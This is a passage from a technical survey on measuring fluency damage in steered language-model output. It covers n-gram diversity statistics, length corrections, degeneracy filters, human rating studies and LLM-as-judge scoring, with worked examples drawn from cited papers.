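This ratio ignores word order. To capture some of it, researchers count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number of n-grams. The carrot sentence contains nine 2-grams, or bigrams, but "you are", "are a" and "a carrot" each occur twice, so only six are different and distinct-2 is 0.67. The n-gram repetition rate is usually one minus distinct-n, here 0.33. A stricter version counts every occurrence of an n-gram that appears more than once,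 which gives six out of nine, or 0.67, so papers need to specify which version they use. Longer n-grams distinguish loops from ordinary prose better, because ordinary prose often repeats "of the" but seldom repeats a run of four words.

N-gram entropy also depends on how evenly the n-grams are spread. If f(g) is the share of a text's n-grams that are g, the entropy is

−Σ f(g) · log f(g)

N-gram entropy is zero when a text consists of a single n-gram repeated throughout. In a text with m n-grams, it reaches its maximum, log m, when they are all different.

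Compression ratio measures repetition with a file compressor such as gzip, which shortens text by replacing repeated stretches with short references to earlier copies. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) defines the ratio as the uncompressed length divided by the compressed length, so a higher value means more repetition. Suppose the carrot sentence is 44 bytes long, and an idealised compressor stores it once and adds a 4-byte instruction to repeat it four more times. Five copies then shrink from 220 bytes to 48, a ratio of 4.6.

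The other statistics come out as follows for one copy of the carrot sentence and for five:

| Statistic | One copy | Five copies | Less repetitive when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 0.60 | 0.12 | higher |
| Distinct-2 | 0.67 | 0.14 | higher |
| 2-gram repetition rate | 0.33 | 0.86 | lower |
| 4-gram repetition rate | 0.14 | 0.81 | lower |
| Bigram entropy (nats) | 1.74 | 1.88 | higher |

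Unlike the other statistics, entropy rises slightly when the sentence loops. Copying a sentence barely changes the shares of its bigrams and adds one new bigram, "carrot if", where the copies join. The loop's entropy is low for its length, since a 50-word text with no repeated bigram would reach 3.89, but the raw score isn't adjusted for length.

The other counts change as expected when steered text loops. In Braun and colleagues' summaries, distinct-2 fell from 0.93 without steering to 0.84 at strength 1 and 0.53 at strength 2. Braun and colleagues also compute distinct-2 on pairs of characters, which is useful for languages written without spaces between words.

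### Why longer texts score lower

The ratio of different words to total words tends to fall as a text gets longer, because new words become rarer. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, point out that researchers met this problem decades ago when they used the ratio to study children's speech, and children who said more got lower scores. Liu and colleagues drew sets of 2,000 sentences of various lengths, some from film subtitles and some from an artificial distribution of words. Scores fell sharply with length in both cases, even though the artificial distribution stayed the same.

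For a writer who picks words at random from 1,000 equally likely ones, the chance that a given word never comes up in C picks is (999/1000)^C, so the expected number of different words is 1000 · [1 − (999/1000)^C]. That is about 302 for a text of 360 words and 632 for a text of 1,000. The type-token ratio therefore falls from 0.84 to 0.63 only because the text is longer. Answers in the compassion steering experiment are roughly 360 words long at low strengths and 1,000 at high strengths.

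Liu and colleagues correct for length by dividing the number of different words, N, by the number that such a random writer would be expected to produce with a vocabulary of V words:

N / ( V · [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C] )

They tested this expectation-adjusted score on ten dialogue systems whose responses crowd workers had rated for diversity. The rank correlation with the ratings rose from 0.42 to 0.62 on one dataset, but only from 0.62 to 0.65 on the other. Two of the systems had tied on the original score, but the adjusted score and the raters both ranked the one with longer responses higher. With only ten systems, the improvement is suggestive at best. On Twitter data, the adjusted score still fell as length increased, perhaps because people pack more into a short post.

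A more basic problem for steering is that the correction works on large pools of responses but does almost nothing for a single answer. With a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, the size Liu and colleagues use in their simulation, a text of 1,000 tokens chosen at random would contain about 984 different ones. Dividing by 984 instead of 1,000 changes the score by less than 2 per cent. Real writers repeat words like "the" and "of" much earlier than random choice would, so the score still depends on length. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the formula to individual texts and describes the result as independent of length, but the arithmetic doesn't support that at ordinary answer lengths.

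*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff with BREAD* (2023) corrects redundancy scores in a similar way, dividing each by the lowest value possible for a document of that length. Long documents can't get near that minimum because they run out of new symbols. The paper therefore replaces the document's length n in the calculation with 5000n/(n + 5000), which never exceeds 5,000.

A simpler solution is to cut each text into fixed windows of, say, 50 words, compute the ratio within each, and average the results. This makes long and short texts comparable but misses repeats further apart than the window length. If a model writes a 100-word paragraph four times, the average is the same as if it had written it once. Periodic-400, the generator that cycles through the 400 most common tokens, already has high word entropy despite its repetition, and it would score a perfect 1.0 in every 50-token window.

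The other option is to compare each text with good texts of the same length. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) groups 800,000 stories from two language models by word count and finds the cut-offs that divide each group into tenths by diversity score. A new story's score is its rank among stories of the same length. For steering, the natural reference group is the unsteered model's output. The method works with any of the statistics and requires no assumption about how words are distributed. But it needs enough unsteered texts at each length, and these may not exist if steering makes answers three times as long. In that case, the fallback is a shared length limit.

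### Sameness across outputs

A model can avoid all repetition within an answer and still give the same answer every time. "A carrot snaps with a bright, clean crack" has seven different words out of eight, a type-token ratio of 0.88. If a steered model gives that answer to 100 different requests, the average ratio is still 0.88, but the pooled answers contain only seven different words out of 800, a ratio of 0.009. Macocco and colleagues compute the ratio for each output and average the results, while Liu and colleagues pool the responses. A pooled score combines repetition within answers and repetition between them, so it can't show which kind steering has caused.

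Pooled counts also miss answers that share their content but not their wording. The average similarity that Macocco and colleagues compute between outputs does catch them, because it compares the texts' meaning vectors, or embeddings. For two texts with vectors u and v, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

(u · v) / (|u| |v|)

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and about 0 for unrelated texts. With 1,000 outputs, the average covers 499,500 pairs.

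The average similarity between pairs of outputs can be the same for a set of mildly similar texts and a set that contains only a few different ones. If a model gives one answer to 50 requests and an unrelated answer to 50 others, about half the pairs have a similarity of 1 and the rest 0, for an average of 0.49. A hundred different answers on one broad topic could have the same average. The average also depends on the target and on how varied the prompts are, so the fairest comparison is with outputs that the same model writes for the same prompts when simply asked to mention carrots.

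*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compares many diversity scores for sets of texts and finds that compression ratios carry much the same information as slower n-gram comparisons. It recommends reporting the compression ratio together with the repetition of long n-grams and Self-BLEU, which measures how many word sequences each text shares with the others. These three scores correlate only weakly with one another, so each adds information.

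### Filters for degenerate text

These statistics are often more useful for rejecting individual outputs than for scoring them. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, steered two models towards a verb tense, such as the past, or a grammatical aspect, such as the progressive ("is driving"). They count an output as degenerate unless it contains a verb and passes four tests:

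| Statistic | Must be | One copy of the carrot sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram (single-word) repetition rate | below 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 2-gram repetition rate | below 0.3 | 0.33 |
| 4-gram repetition rate | below 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Diversity | above 0.5 | 0.43 |

Diversity here is the product of three values, each of which is one minus the repetition rate for 2-, 3- or 4-grams. For the carrot sentence, that is 0.67 × 0.75 × 0.86, or about 0.43. The sentence fails three of the four tests before it starts to loop.

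Klerings and colleagues search over layers and steering strengths for the setting with the highest efficacy, which is the share of outputs that show the target tense or aspect and are not degenerate. Degenerate outputs that the filter misses can therefore count as successes and influence which strength they choose.

The main problem that repetition and word-variety statistics miss is a change of subject. When asked for a sentence, the unsteered Llama model wrote about background checks for new employees. When steered towards the past tense, it wrote a well-formed sentence about sunshine at a wedding. In another task the model had to copy "He has thought about this", and when steered towards the past it wrote "He had not thought about anything else", which is fluent and in the right tense but has a different meaning. Klerings and colleagues acknowledge that none of their four main metrics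 captures such shifts, and they measured them separately with BERTScore, which compares two texts by the embeddings of their words. Steered and unsteered outputs had an average similarity of 0.56 when the model could write any sentence, and 0.77 when it had to rewrite a given sentence in another tense or aspect.

The filter also rejects some good sentences. In one printed example of successful steering, a woman gives her age and how many years she has spent as a vegetarian and as a vegan. Six of the sentence's 21 words are repeats, a unigram repetition rate of 0.29, so the filter would reject it.

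The cut-offs suit the single sentences the models were writing. Longer texts fail the unigram test because of their length alone. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) gives a readable six-sentence explanation of a credit decision with a type-token ratio of 0.64, and therefore a unigram repetition rate of 0.36. Anyone applying the cut-offs to paragraphs should first check how many unsteered outputs the cut-offs reject.

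### Broken text that passes and good text that fails

Strings of unrelated words can score well on measures of word variety. The fragment "there so not of the. so many days and", which one of the steering methods in *AXBENCH* produced, has eight different words out of nine, a ratio of 0.89, slightly higher than that of the sentence about the carrot's clean crack. None of its bigrams repeats, so it would pass all four numerical tests in Klerings and colleagues' filter. It would fail only the requirement for a verb, which a single stray verb would satisfy. A repetition penalty can make these scores more misleading, because it raises them directly even if the model stops repeating itself only by switching to unrelated words.

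Counting parts of speech helps only a little. Macocco and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the proportions of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in steered and unsteered text. This would detect a steered model that writes almost only nouns. But shuffling the words of a good paragraph changes neither those proportions (provided the tagger still labels each word correctly) nor the type-token ratio, so neither measure would detect the shuffling.

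A loop can also go undetected if its wording changes each time. For example, this invented answer makes the same point three times: "Carrots are healthy. Eating this vegetable does you good. Few foods benefit people more than these orange roots." Its 18 words are all different, so its type-token ratio is 1.0, the highest possible. Embeddings can help here too, by measuring how similar the sentences in an output are to each other.

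Repetition statistics give poor scores to good writing that needs to repeat itself. Lists are the clearest example, but refrains and legal definitions have the same problem. Cedro and Martens also print a plain, list-like version of the credit explanation, which introduces each factor with the same phrase about its importance. It is grammatical and easy to check, but its distinct-2 is only 0.62. Its 2-gram repetition rate is therefore 0.38, too high to pass Klerings and colleagues' filter.

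Steering complicates these statistics further because the target itself can require repetition. Suppose an unsteered answer has 50 words, 40 of them different. If steering replaces five words that each occurred once with "carrot", only 36 different words remain, and the ratio drops from 0.80 to 0.72 even if the answer reads just as well. Style targets can also reduce word variety. When Braun and colleagues combined steering and prompting to make summaries simpler, word repetition increased because simple language uses a smaller vocabulary, so the lower variety was partly a sign that the steering had worked. As with perplexity, prompted text that shows the same target is a better baseline than unsteered text.

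### An entropy score labelled "fluency"

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question, such as who is president. Like strong steering, it can damage the model's writing. Researchers in that field commonly report a score they call fluency, which is a weighted sum of the entropies of a text's 2-grams and 3-grams. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Editing*, use the score but show with four examples that it can fail:

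| Text | "Fluency" | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Asks who heads the US government, then answers | 538.34 | 6.08 |
| Asks the same question four times in different words, then answers | 538.89 | 52.03 |
| Asks where Google has its headquarters, offers four options, then answers | 527.31 | 3.06 |
| Answers the question about Google twice, then runs into computer code | 572.03 | 39.72 |

The repetitive text about the president scores slightly higher than the direct answer, and the text that runs into code scores highest of all. (The direct answer also gets a fact about the president's term wrong, which no count of words could reveal.)

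The code gets a high score because it is full of n-grams that appear nowhere else in the text, and the repeated question gets one because it is long. When counted by words, the direct version has 45 words and a bigram entropy of 3.52 nats, while the repetitive version has 79 words and an entropy of 3.43 nats. A longer text can contain more different bigrams, which raises its entropy by almost as much as the repetition lowers it. The 2-gram repetition rate, which divides by the number of bigrams, separates the two texts easily, at 0.18 for the direct version and 0.47 for the repetitive one. In this case, a simpler count would have detected the reworded loop that the entropy score missed, because the rewordings share phrases such as "what is the", unlike the three sentences about carrots.

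Qi and colleagues responded by adding the perplexity ratio, which is the perplexity of what the model writes after the edited answer divided by the perplexity of the question and answer together. Dividing allows for the newly edited answer itself being surprising. The ratio flags both bad texts in the table, but an exact loop would lower its numerator, so it shares perplexity's main weakness. The two scores can also put different methods first. On one dataset, Qi and colleagues' own editing method came fourth of five on "fluency", at 562.70 against 580.10 for the leader, but had the best perplexity ratio, 15.50 against 27.33 for the next best.

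### Combining variety with perplexity

Perplexity is good at detecting unrelated words and bad at detecting loops, and n-gram counts are the reverse, so it makes sense to combine them. Cedro and Martens propose the fluency-diversity rate, for which higher is better:

(distinct-2)² / ln(perplexity)

The score was developed to distinguish explanations that read as a connected story from those that read as a list. Its denominator is the average loss per token in nats. The connected example, with a distinct-2 of 0.92 and a perplexity of 15.10, scores 0.31. The list-like example scores 0.25, although its perplexity is only 4.65.

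The same formula can be tried on the main kinds of broken text, with plausible values for perplexity:

| Text | Distinct-2 | Perplexity | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good sentence with no repeated bigram | 1.00 | 20 | 0.33 |
| Unrelated words | 1.00 | 3,000 | 0.12 |
| The carrot sentence five times | 0.14 | 2 | 0.03 |

This is the right order, and neither distinct-2 nor perplexity produces it alone. The rate also catches the mixed text that a perplexity band misses, in which 50 unrelated words come before 150 tokens of looping. If the loop is ten tokens long, distinct-2 is about 0.30 and the rate is 0.05.

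Squaring distinct-2 lets the score penalize repetition even when repetition lowers the average loss. Suppose a model writes the same ten-word sentence ten times. The sentence has no repeated bigrams and an average loss of 3 nats, and the scorer predicts every repeated word perfectly. The repetition cuts the average loss to a tenth of its original value and distinct-2 to roughly a tenth. Without the square, the repeated text would score 0.34, about the same as the single sentence at 0.33. With the square, the repeated text scores 0.03 and the single sentence still scores 0.33.

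The rate still fails on text that is fluent but empty. To show how easily standard metrics can go wrong, Cedro and Martens wrote a paragraph of tautologies, including "the outcome is what it is, because the model made a prediction". The paragraph has a distinct-2 of 0.94 and a perplexity of 17.37. Their formula gives it a score of 0.31, the same as the genuine explanation.

Lists still score lower. In tests on six datasets, explanations produced from a fixed template scored between 0.20 and 0.27, and those written by a language model scored between 0.28 and 0.46. This is intended if the aim is to reward storytelling, but a measure of steering damage would be penalizing text that has nothing wrong with it. Length is also a problem because distinct-2 falls as texts get longer, and squaring it makes the drop steeper.

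When a text has hardly any repeated bigrams, the numerator is close to 1, so the rate is roughly one divided by the average loss and ranks texts as perplexity does. A string of stock phrases with a perplexity of 3 would score 0.91, and a well-written passage in an unusual style with a perplexity of 60 would score 0.24.

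## Human ratings of steered text

An attentive reader can tell a paragraph of tautologies from a real explanation, even when the two match on word variety and perplexity. Human ratings are therefore the most direct measure of damage, and researchers also use them to check the other measures. Their drawbacks are cost and noise. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) paid 190 people £7.50 each to rate 48 texts, which took about an hour, and individual raters still agreed only loosely. Other human checks have been smaller. *AXBENCH*, for example, used five raters.

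### How to build a rating study

Researchers first decide which texts people will read. They need outputs from every method on the same prompts to compare methods, and outputs at several steering strengths, including zero, to find where damage begins. Choosing outputs at random stops them from favouring good examples. Rating each method only at its best strength saves money, but it leaves out most of the broken texts, so raters have fewer differences to find.

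Raters should not know which method or strength produced a text, because raters who expect damage will look for it. Showing the texts in random order also helps, because an awkward paragraph seems better right after gibberish. In the human study from *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, no rater rated two responses to the same instruction, so raters could not mark one down by comparing it with the other.

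Each point on the scale needs a written description, called an anchor. For fluency, that study used 0 for incomprehensible or repetitive text, 1 for noticeable errors or awkward phrasing, and 2 for text that is "fluent and almost perfect". The instructions also said what to ignore. Without such a note, raters marked down lists and headings as bad writing, as well as concepts that appeared where they did not belong, even though steering puts concepts into unrelated answers.

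The order of questions matters because one judgement can affect the next. For example, a rater who knows that the user asked about a sound may give a low fluency score to a well-written answer about vitamins. The study therefore showed raters the response alone for the fluency rating, then added the instruction for the relevance rating, and finally showed the concept, without letting them go back.

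Check items are texts with a known correct score, used to catch raters who are careless or have misunderstood the task. One check item repeated the same sentence three times, and its correct fluency score was 0. The other was an unsteered answer to a translation request, and its correct score for the concept of product development was 0. The researchers excluded anyone who got either wrong.

Several raters per text reduce the effect of individual taste. Suppose that a share r of the variation in single ratings comes from real differences between texts, and the rest from differences between raters and from chance. The corresponding share for the average of k raters is

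kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0.33, the share is 0.60 with three raters and 0.83 with ten. This share is one form of the intraclass correlation, a standard measure of rater agreement.

Practice can also improve agreement between raters. Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025), in *From Passive to Persuasive*, steered a model towards empathy in text-message conversations and towards better bargaining. Their three raters, who did not know which condition each text came from, first practised on 75 texts and discussed their disagreements. The final score was the one that at least two raters gave, or the median if all three differed. The intraclass correlation for the average of the three raters rose from 0.77 on the practice texts to 0.88 on the empathy texts. Practice may not explain the whole increase, because the practice texts came from the bargaining task.

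Researchers can ask raters to score each text on a scale or to choose the better of two texts. A scale shows how good each text is, but some raters score more strictly than others. Pairwise choices do not require a shared standard, and they can separate two texts that would both get full marks. However, a text can win every comparison and still be bad if the texts it is compared with are worse. The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of text sources. For example, 13 sources make 78 pairs.

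### Clarity at eight steering strengths

Diallo and colleagues steered a version of Llama 3 towards anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. They computed a difference-of-means vector for each emotion from labelled Reddit comments and added it at every layer, at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. Early tests had shown that the text often broke down beyond 0.35, so they did not ask people to rate anything stronger.

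The model answered 19 prompts, such as a request to compare coffee and tea, for every combination of emotion and strength. Ten people rated the 48 texts for each prompt in random order, which gave more than 7,000 ratings. They used sliders from 0 to 7 to rate how intense each emotion was and how comprehensible the text was. Diallo and colleagues had recruited 227 people but excluded 37 who failed a test of recognising emotion in writing or finished suspiciously quickly.

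Comprehensibility held up at low strengths and then fell, as these averages for three of the emotions show:

| Steering strength | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility, steered towards anger | 5.91 | 5.90 | 5.79 | 5.66 | 5.58 | 5.16 | 5.00 | 4.10 |
| Comprehensibility, steered towards fear | 5.79 | 5.78 | 5.84 | 5.69 | 5.43 | 5.22 | 4.90 | 4.11 |
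| Comprehensibility, steered towards disgust | 5.83 | 5.86 | 5.87 | 5.70 | 4.97 | 4.66 | 3.47 | 2.77 |
| Perceived disgust, steered towards disgust | 0.75 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 1.98 | 3.21 | 4.54 | 4.60 | 4.86 |

At strength 0 (the first column), the texts are identical for all three emotions, so participants rated the same text several times. The three averages still differ by up to 0.12, which gives a rough measure of the noise. At strength 0.15, comprehensibility had fallen by 0.25 for anger, 0.13 for disgust and 0.10 for fear, and the drops for disgust and fear are about the size of the noise. At 0.20, it had fallen by 0.86 for disgust and by about a third of a point for anger and fear.

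Diallo and colleagues conclude that strengths up to about 0.15 keep the text clear, but the emotion is still faint at those strengths. By 0.15, perceived disgust had risen by less than a third of its eventual increase. Most of the remaining increase came between 0.15 and 0.25, while comprehensibility fell by about one point. From 0.25 to 0.35, perceived disgust rose by only 0.32 and comprehensibility fell by another 1.89 points.

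The limit also depends on the target. Steering towards joy or sadness did little damage until the highest strength. Steering towards surprise damaged the writing without making it seem more surprising at any strength. Its surprise rating was 1.47 at strength 0 and 1.18 at 0.35, while vocabulary variety and the share of content words fell steeply. Both measures also fell steeply for disgust.

For the five emotions other than surprise, the intraclass correlation was between 0.24 and 0.43 for a single rater and between 0.71 and 0.87 for the average of ten. For surprise it was 0.05 and 0.28, probably because the texts differed too little in surprise for raters to agree on which had more. Diallo and colleagues give no such figures for comprehensibility.

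That gap matters because the comprehensibility question had no anchors beyond "low" and "high". Diallo and colleagues point out that some raters may have judged the grammar and others how abstract the content was. Comprehensibility also differs from fluency and coherence, since a text that says "The carrot is orange" ten times is still easy to understand. As steering towards disgust grew stronger, the standard deviation of the ratings rose from 1.52 to 2.47. The average of 2.77 at the highest strength may therefore combine readable texts with broken ones, or lenient raters with strict ones.

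### How closely automatic ratings followed

For each emotion, Diallo and colleagues correlated the average human rating of its intensity at the eight strengths with the average score from an emotion classifier. The correlations ranged from 0.157 for surprise to 0.985 for disgust, with a mean of 0.776. The paper's abstract describes this mean as the correlation between human and automatic ratings of quality, but the ratings were of emotion intensity.

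These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, even about emotion, because two series that both rise usually correlate strongly. For example, the numbers from 1 to 8 and their squares have a correlation of 0.98. A high correlation shows that people and the classifier both detected more disgust as steering strength increased, but they could still disagree about which of two texts at the same strength expressed more disgust.

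Diallo and colleagues had the model that wrote the texts rate their comprehensibility from 1 to 10, with instructions that asked about clarity and logical coherence. They don't report a correlation with the human ratings, but they do report that the human and model curves began to fall at about the same strength and that the order of the emotions was consistent. This supports using automatic ratings to find where average clarity starts to drop for a given emotion, but doesn't show that the ratings can identify which individual texts have broken down.

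### When most texts get the top score

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* does test agreement on individual texts. Its human study compared a new way of computing steering vectors with three existing steering methods and an unsteered model. Each answered 60 instructions, six for each of ten *AXBENCH* concepts, such as fishing, dog training and islands. The study excluded four of the 300 texts because of errors with the judge, which was based on Qwen2.5-32B. The judge scored all of the remaining 296, and 23 human raters each scored 17 or 18 of them.

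The researchers left out concepts about punctuation and function words, such as "the" and "of", because successful steering towards them looks the same as damage. A model steered towards commas might write "The sound, is, loud, and, then, it, stops". The commas show the concept but also ruin the sentence, so researchers can't tell from a low fluency score whether the steering was too strong. The results therefore apply to topics that can appear in ordinary prose.

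Raters gave 77 per cent of the texts top marks for fluency. This is a ceiling effect, where too many scores are at the top of the scale to show differences among the better texts. The choice of steering strengths probably contributed. Each method ran at the strength with the best composite score from the judge, and because that score penalises poor fluency, choosing strengths this way had already removed many damaged texts.

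The rank correlation between human and judge scores was 0.194 for fluency, compared with 0.548 for both concept and relevance. The paper attributes the lower fluency correlation mainly to the ceiling effect, but also to the judge being stricter than people. The judge gave 175 of the texts a 1, and people scored fluency 0.33 points higher on average.

This explanation is partly right. On a three-point scale, strictness can lower a rank correlation. Where people give many texts a 2, a strict judge divides the same texts between 1 and 2, so it ranks texts that people have tied. The published counts suggest that if the judge and the raters never disagreed about which of two texts was better, and differed only in where they drew the lines between 0, 1 and 2, the correlation would still be only roughly 0.5. The ceiling and the stricter judge can therefore explain a fall from 1 to about 0.5, but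 something else must explain the further fall to 0.194.

Noise in the human ratings is one likely cause, because a judge will struggle to match distinctions that people don't reproduce. Only 94 of the texts had more than one rater, and on those, raters gave the same fluency score 71 per cent of the time. Two people who each gave 77 per cent of texts the top score at random would match about 63 per cent of the time, so by that estimate Cohen's kappa is only about 0.2. The paper instead reports 0.78 on Gwet's AC2, which estimates chance agreement differently and so falls less when most texts get the same score. The two figures are compatible because the raters agreed that most of the texts were fluent but agreed poorly about which ones were not.

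The instructions also differed, because people were told to ignore formatting and the judge's fluency prompt did not mention it. The judge may therefore have marked down some lists and headings that the raters ignored. The data are not enough to separate this effect from rater noise or real mistakes by the judge. The correlation of 0.194 does not prove that the judge is bad at rating fluency, but the paper's explanation does not rule that out.

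### What one rater per text allows

People and the judge ranked the five methods in the same order on the composite score. The new method scored 1.01 with both, while the runner-up scored 0.50 and 0.66. Each average covers about 59 texts, enough to cancel much of the noise.

However, the composite ranking is weak evidence about fluency. The composite is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any of them is 0. When fluency and relevance are both 2, a concept rating of 0, 1 or 2 gives a composite of 0, 1.5 or 2. Most texts received the top fluency rating, but the concept was often missing, especially from unsteered text. The differences between methods therefore come mostly from the concept ratings, on which people and the judge agreed better.

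Although most texts have only one rating, the study can detect large differences in average fluency between methods. The counts suggest that two methods would have to differ by roughly a quarter of a point on the scale from 0 to 2 for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. But a single rating is a poor basis for labelling an individual text as broken, and researchers need such labels to test a filter or a judge.

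Ties also make the fluency results look reassuring. The paper reports that the new method's responses were at least as fluent as each rival steering method's on 74 to 79 per cent of instructions, but so many responses got top scores that ties account for a large part of that. Compared with the unsteered model, the figure was 67 per cent, so the unsteered response was rated more fluent on the remaining third. Each method ran at a single tuned strength for each concept, so the study can't show how human ratings change as steering gets stronger.

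### Choosing between two texts

Pairwise choices avoid the ceiling because raters can't give both texts the top score. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) used such choices to compare prompting, two kinds of fine-tuning and two kinds of activation steering, all aimed at emotions. Raters saw a prompt and two completions from different methods, and chose which expressed the target emotion more strongly and which was more fluent. Five raters each judged 200 pairs.

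The raters' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0.59. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. If raters chose left and right equally often, chance disagreement would be 50 per cent, so an alpha of 0.59 would mean that two raters disagreed on about one pair in five. The paper gives one alpha for both questions, so agreement on fluency alone could be higher or lower. The human ratings broadly matched those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the gaps between methods were smaller.

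All five raters were among the paper's authors. The screen did not name the methods, but people who have built the methods and read many of their outputs may recognise the style of each. The raters also had an interest in agreeing with GPT-4o, because they relied partly on it to evaluate more than 15,000 configurations. The same result from paid strangers would be stronger evidence, although these raters' choices were not necessarily wrong.

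The comparison also covered a narrow range of quality. Banayeeanzade and colleagues used the best version of each method and kept methods for further analysis only if GPT-4o gave their outputs an average fluency score of at least 4 out of 5. The results can help in choosing between methods that already produce well-written text, but they provide little evidence about whether people and GPT-4o would agree on badly damaged text.

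### Damage that raters miss

To save time, researchers often show people only the beginning of a text, so the raters miss any breakdown that comes later. Franca and Tong had nine people compare the first 35 words of texts from 12 trained models, mostly diffusion models, and from real web pages. They converted 300 choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Real text came third (1,555), behind the diffusion models ELF-M (1,628) and Plaid (1,594). Four language models judged the complete 1,024-token texts, and all four ranked real text first.

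ELF-M's 73-point lead over real text doesn't show that people prefer machine writing. A lead of that size means ELF-M should win about 60 per cent of the time, and with only 41 to 49 comparisons per source, it could be due to chance. Excerpt length may not be the only reason the human and automatic rankings differ, since they also came from different kinds of reader. But a 35-word excerpt, about a twentieth of the full text, is long enough to judge grammar and too short to show whether a text stays on its subject.

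Steered text carries the same risk because loops often take time to develop. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces*, people read responses of at most 128 tokens, although the main experiments allowed 300. In a separate test, a judge rated the replies in steered conversations that ran for 20 turns. With ordinary difference-of-means steering, the share of replies scoring at least 1 out of 2 for fluency dropped from 65 per cent in the first few turns to 13 per cent in the last few, as the model fell into loops. Human ratings of only the first reply would not have shown most of that decline.

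Raters can also miss small differences. On a three-point scale, a flawless answer and one with a slightly clumsy sentence may both count as "almost perfect". A finer scale helps only if people use it consistently. Diallo and colleagues' sliders moved in steps of 0.1, but the comprehensibility ratings had a standard deviation of at least 1.3 at every strength in the table above.

Halving the error in an average rating takes about four times as many rated texts. Chebrolu and colleagues had only 10 to 46 texts per condition. On their five-point scale, single replies averaged 3.53 with their steering method and 2.54 without steering, but even this difference of almost one point was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

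Raters miss some errors because they mentally correct them while reading quickly. "Carrot it snap with crack bright" is ungrammatical, but its meaning is clear, so comprehensibility ratings may not reflect the error. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* attributes its raters' generous fluency scores partly to their inferring the intended meaning. Time pressure probably makes this worse. Diallo and colleagues' participants spent an average of about 80 seconds reading each text and setting seven sliders, and the fastest spent less than 18 seconds.

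Contradictions are harder still, because the reader has to remember an earlier sentence and compare it with a later one. Chebrolu and colleagues asked their raters ten questions about each empathy text. Agreement was lowest on whether the reply contradicted itself, with an intraclass correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.84 to 0.93 for the other nine questions. Agreement about contradictions was 0.92 on the bargaining texts, so people can agree about them in some kinds of text. Raters would be more likely to catch the contradiction in the Finnair summary if they had to mark the two conflicting sentences or check each claim against the original article.

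## Language models as judges of fluency and coherence

Human ratings are too expensive for many steering experiments. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that turns a request such as "be funny" into changes to a model's activations. They collected 9,576 responses from each of two Llama models. At the rate Diallo and colleagues paid, having people rate each response once would have cost about £3,000. Sprejer and colleagues instead used a judge, a language model prompted to rate text against written criteria.

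A language model judge can rate whichever quality the prompt describes, whereas perplexity and word counts each measure one fixed quantity. This flexibility helps only if the judge follows the prompt. The wording of the prompt and the program that parses the judge's answer can also introduce errors.

### One text through a judge

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) print several steered texts with their scores in *Sweep Less, Steer More*. They steered Gemma-2-9B towards corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or modification, and asked whether it would agree to talk in the style of a particular book. At a steering strength of 2, the model agreed and asked about the book. At 10, it agreed, then wrote "What's gonna make it even better?" over and over.

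To score the looping text, a program inserts it into the fluency prompt from *AXBENCH* and sends it to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The prompt labels the text a "sentence fragment" and omits the user's request and the steering target. It instructs the judge to consider only fluency and to disregard completeness, relevance, informativeness and coherence with any broader context. The judge first describes any unnatural phrasing, awkward transitions, grammatical errors or repetitive structures, then gives a rating of 0, 1 or 2. It gave the looping text a rating of 0 and the answer at strength 2 a rating of 2.

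The explanation comes first because a language model writes from left to right, so only the text before a rating can influence it. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, tested the effect by having GPT-3.5 rate summaries that people had already rated:

| What the judge writes | Correlation with people, fluency | Average over four qualities |
|---|---|---|
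| Score only | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Score, then explanation | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Analysis, then score | 0.41 | 0.52 |

An explanation written after the score cannot affect it, so the rise from 0.40 to 0.45 must come from the change in the prompt or from chance. Some of the rise to 0.52 may come from the same sources. The best results also required several randomly sampled ratings per text. When the judge always output its most probable token, analysing first gave a correlation of only 0.37 for fluency, about the same as giving a score alone.

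A program then extracts the rating from the judge's answer. Hundia and colleagues' program looks for a number in double square brackets, then in single brackets, then after the word "Score", and finally at the end of the answer. If it still finds nothing after three retries, it records a 0.

In the last step, Hundia and colleagues keep a combination of layer and steering strength only if more than 28 of its 32 responses score at least 1 for fluency. They need this filter because the same judge, using a different prompt, gave the looping text +3 for corrigibility on a scale from −5 to 5. That score becomes 0.8 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the text would otherwise count as a strong success.

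A mean rating doesn't show how many texts were rated zero. A mean fluency of 1.5 could come from half the texts being slightly awkward and the rest fine, or from a quarter being gibberish and the rest fine. Reporting the share of zeros alongside the mean distinguishes the two cases.

### Why the fluency judge receives only the text

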